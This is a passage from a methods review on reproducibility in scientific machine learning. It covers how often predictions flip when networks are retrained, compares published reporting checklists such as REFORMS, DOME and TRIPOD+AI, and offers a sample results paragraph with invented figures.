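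Miller and Blume also tested their measures on the GUSTO-I data, where the treatment threshold was about 7%. The networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but these patients' estimates were usually so far above the threshold that the decision did not change. Papers should therefore report both how much predictions vary and whether that variation changes decisions. Miller and Blume's proposed checklist includes both, along with whether some groups of patients have less stable predictions and which modelling choices cause the instability.

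### Reporting label flips beside accuracy

Prastalo and Jablonka propose that papers on scientific machine learning report cross-sample churn in a column beside accuracy and, optionally, the divergence between predicted probabilities. In their comparison, only bagging reliably reduced label flips, but without the churn column it would look interchangeable with deep ensembles.

To make the column useful, a paper should state whether the researchers varied the seed, the data or both, how many networks they trained, and how many ways they split the data into training and test sets.

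Ranking molecules by how much two retrained networks' predictions differ gives a chemist a list of doubtful molecules to review, perhaps by searching the literature or running an assay. An average flip rate does not identify these molecules. On BACE, the top tenth of the ranking, about 24 molecules, contained 33% of the label flips, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

A cheaper ranking uses only one network's predictive entropy,

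entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to label c. With two labels, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the network gives each a probability of 50%, and falls to 0.20 at 95% and 5%. On BACE, the tenth of molecules with the highest entropy contained 27% of the flips. The gap was larger on BBB-Martins, where the two methods found 60% and 46%. Entropy costs nothing extra, but it misses molecules for which each network is confident and the two disagree.

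More retrainings improve the ranking. When the ranking used all ten of Prastalo and Jablonka's networks, the top 30% of molecules contained 58% to 100% of the flips, 10 to 24 percentage points more than with one extra retraining.

In broader guidelines, Apicella and colleagues recommend training several networks while changing one source of randomness at a time, then comparing their accuracy, their predictions and the features they rely on. Researchers who average the importance scores should also report how much the scores vary or how often each feature ranks near the top. They should report inputs on which good networks strongly disagree as uncertain, rather than giving each a single unqualified label. Testing each source of randomness separately requires training more networks, since ten for each of three sources makes thirty. This is worthwhile for studying the causes of instability,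 but a chemist who only wants to know whether a prediction is stable can change all the sources at once.

### Tests on other data

Stress tests are more informative when researchers run them on several retrained networks. If all the networks fail, retraining with new seeds won't solve the problem, and the training data or objective probably has to change. If only some fail, the average score hides the differences between them, and the ordinary test set could not have shown researchers which networks to choose. Papers should therefore report the range of results across networks for each stress test.

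Replication needs new measurements, which many papers lack. *DOME Registry* notes that most machine-learning publications in biology have no laboratory validation and rely on computational tests. A laboratory that can make only a few measurements can still choose them to test the paper's main claim. If the claim concerns one molecule, measuring that molecule is more useful than measuring a hundred others chosen at random.

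### What the published standards require

Kapoor and Narayanan observed in 2023 that most checklists for machine learning served particular research communities, leaving general standards underdeveloped. In 2024 they and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a list of 32 questions for any science that uses machine learning. Four other standards cover related ground:

- NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist. *Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG* traces its use there to 2019, when the conference adopted a version by Joelle Pineau and colleagues.
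- DOME, short for Data, Optimization, Model, Evaluation, covers supervised learning in biology.
- TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out its 27 items.
- Benjamin Heil and colleagues proposed bronze, silver and gold levels of reproducibility for the life sciences in 2021.

The table compares their main requirements, using the 2025 version of the NeurIPS checklist:

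| Standard | Repeating the run | Variation between runs | Changes in individual predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Data, code, software environment and a script that reproduces the results | Uncertainty estimates and how the researchers calculated them | No separate item |
| NeurIPS checklist | Enough detail to reproduce the main results; authors state whether they share data and code | Error bars, with the sources of variation they cover | No separate item |
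| DOME | Availability of software and settings | Confidence intervals for performance | No separate item, but asks whether the raw evaluation files are available |
| TRIPOD+AI | Model-building steps and availability of code | Confidence intervals for performance | No separate item |
| Heil and colleagues | Bronze: public data, code and models. Silver: deterministic analysis. Gold: the whole analysis runs from one command | No requirement | No requirement |

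Heil and colleagues set the strictest standard for repeating a run, but a project could reach their gold level after training one network with one seed. The NeurIPS checklist comes closest to requiring retraining, because authors must state whether their error bars reflect the starting weights, the way the data were split or something else. A confidence interval alone is not enough to show how much results vary between retrained networks, because it may reflect only the choice of test cases.

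None of the five has a separate item on how often individual predictions change after retraining. The omission is surprising in TRIPOD+AI, since Riley and Collins both helped write it. Adding one question would fill much of this gap: "What share of predicted labels would change if the model were retrained, and on what data did you measure this?"

General standards also need to be adapted to each field. *Interpretation of the DOME Recommendations for Machine Learning in Proteomics and Metabolomics* argues that because DOME is broad enough for any biological discipline, it needs specific guidance and examples in each one. For example, a threshold that is useful for flips in patient risk will not suit predictions of how proteins behave in a measuring instrument.

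*Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* combines earlier medical guidelines into one checklist, which all the journals of JMIR Publications have adopted. Checklists with levels, like the one by Heil and colleagues, let a small laboratory meet basic requirements first. Microscopists have a similar checklist with "minimal", "recommended" and "ideal" levels, which *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics* applies to a published paper.

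### Whether researchers follow the standards

The available evidence suggests that many machine-learning papers have incomplete reporting. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* found poor and variable reporting in cancer research. That review used the original TRIPOD reporting guideline, which was designed for regression, but nearly all its items also apply to machine learning. Most of the biodiversity papers that Ahmed, Kommineni and colleagues reviewed gave no results from repeated training.

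*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* draws on a review of 216 studies that used language models to summarise medical text. Of these, 211 cited no reporting standard, and 192 had a high risk of bias. Researchers can follow good practice without citing a standard, so the first figure overstates the problem somewhat. Summarising text is also a different task from training a network to predict a measurement.

These reviews do not show whether requiring a checklist improves papers. Testing that would mean comparing similar papers with and without a checklist, or papers from the same journal before and after it introduced one. Checklists are also easy to complete carelessly. Gundersen suggests that journals replace free-form reviews with forms that cover the known causes of irreproducible results, as machine-learning conferences already do. The DOME Registry makes compliance more visible by publicly scoring published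 studies.

Sharing code probably helps, but it does not guarantee a sound result. *Evaluating the method reproducibility of deep learning models in biodiversity research* cites an analysis of 255 machine-learning papers in which the main obstacle to reproducing results without the source code was poor explanation of the method.

### When retraining costs too much

Miller and Blume acknowledge that their measures may require too much computing for large models. For most of the medical imaging systems that Bosma and colleagues studied, ten retrainings would take about 75 days on a single GPU. Computing time is much less of a problem for small networks like those trained on BACE.

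Researchers who cannot retrain a model many times have several partial substitutes:

| Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Train one more network | Gives only a rough idea of how stable any one prediction is |
| Repeat only the fine-tuning | Leaves out the randomness of pretraining |
| Retrain a smaller version | The full model may be more stable or less stable |
| Compare saved copies from one training run | The copies are usually too much alike |
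| Use the network's own probabilities | Misses confident predictions that would flip |

Training one more network is usually the best choice if the laboratory has the resources, since it gives both a rough flip rate and a list of inputs with doubtful predictions. Repeating the fine-tuning is a good check when the laboratory plans to keep the same pretrained model.

Scientists cannot retrain closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service, and often cannot check whether the training data included the test cases. The company may also change or withdraw a model. Scientists can at least record the exact version, date, instructions and settings, and keep every output. Poor documentation of instructions, model versions and evaluation methods was a major reason for the high risk of bias that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports.

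Asking a closed model the same question several times measures the randomness in how it generates answers, but this does not replace retraining because the weights stay the same. Comparing models from different companies is a broader test, although Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such models often make the same mistakes. Testing a model on new cases with known answers can measure its average accuracy. If a paper's main finding is a single prediction from a closed model, the researchers need an independent measurement to support it.

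### A results paragraph that reports retraining

Suppose a laboratory trains networks to predict which molecules block an enzyme and wants to report a promising new compound. A typical paper might state that the network was 81% accurate and predicted that compound 17 is active. A reader could not tell from this whether a separately trained network would have made the same prediction.

A better paragraph would give the flip rate, the source of the variation and the votes for compound 17. It would also give the success rate for test molecules with similar votes, because 18 votes out of 20 do not mean a 90% chance of being active. With invented numbers, it could read:

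> We trained 20 networks, each with its own seed and bootstrap resample of the 1,000 training molecules. Mean accuracy on 250 test molecules was 80.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across networks. On average, two networks gave different labels to 14% of the test molecules. This figure was 12% and 17% when we repeated the procedure with two other divisions of the data, and 6% when we changed only the seed. On 120 molecules from a chemical family absent from the training set, mean accuracy was 66%, and individual networks ranged from 57% to 74%. Eighteen of the 20 networks labelled compound 17 active. This compound was in neither the training set nor the test set, but the training set contains other members of its chemical family. Of the 40 test molecules that 17 to 19 networks labelled active, 31 were active (78%; 95% confidence interval, 62% to 88%). We have not assayed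 compound 17 and report it as a candidate for testing. We provide all 20 networks' predictions for every test molecule, together with the data, code, trained weights, software versions, hardware settings and saved random states.
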